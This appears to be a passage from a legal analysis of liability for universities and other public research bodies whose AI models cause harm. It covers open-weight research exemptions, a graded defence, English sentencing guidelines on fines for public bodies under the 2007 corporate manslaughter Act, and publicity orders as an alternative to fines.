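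The same test would work badly for open-weight models. If a company pays an institute to train a model and the institute publishes it, the company gets the model without the liability, even though it has no preferential access. An AI law would need a test based on who chose the project, supplied the compute and decided to publish. Even that test would lead to disputes about informal influence, which is a good reason to have no exemption.

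Research status can still matter under the graded defence. A court should expect less testing of a small model built to study grammar than of one built to find flaws in software. If a safety experiment is designed to carry out certain tests, containing the model can replace running those tests beforehand. Research status should not excuse a university from precautions that the danger plainly requires.

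One objection to fining these bodies is that students bear the cost of a fine on a university, and patients the cost of a fine on an NHS trust. If the state funds the body, much of the money also returns to the Treasury. English courts already have guidance on fines that would harm services. Under the Sentencing Council's guideline on corporate manslaughter and health and safety offences, a court should normally reduce a fine on a public or charitable body substantially if the body shows that the fine would significantly affect its services. Under the guideline on corporate fraud and bribery, courts should also consider a fine's effect on public or charitable work.

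For corporate manslaughter, the Crown Prosecution Service gives a range of fines from £180,000 to £20m, and the guideline's starting point for a large organisation in the most serious category is £7.5m. That is less than 1% of the university's income, so to get the reduction it would have to show what the fine would make it cut. A judge might well reduce the fine if paying it meant losing 150 teaching posts at £50,000 a year each, but the case for a reduction would be weak if the university had ample reserves.

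Courts can also make orders that cost the public less than fines. Under the 2007 Act, a judge can order a convicted organisation to correct its failings and to publicise its conviction. A university might have to set up an independent review of powerful models before release and tell its research partners what went wrong. Universities depend heavily on their reputations with funders and applicants, so the publicity might deter them more than a fine would.
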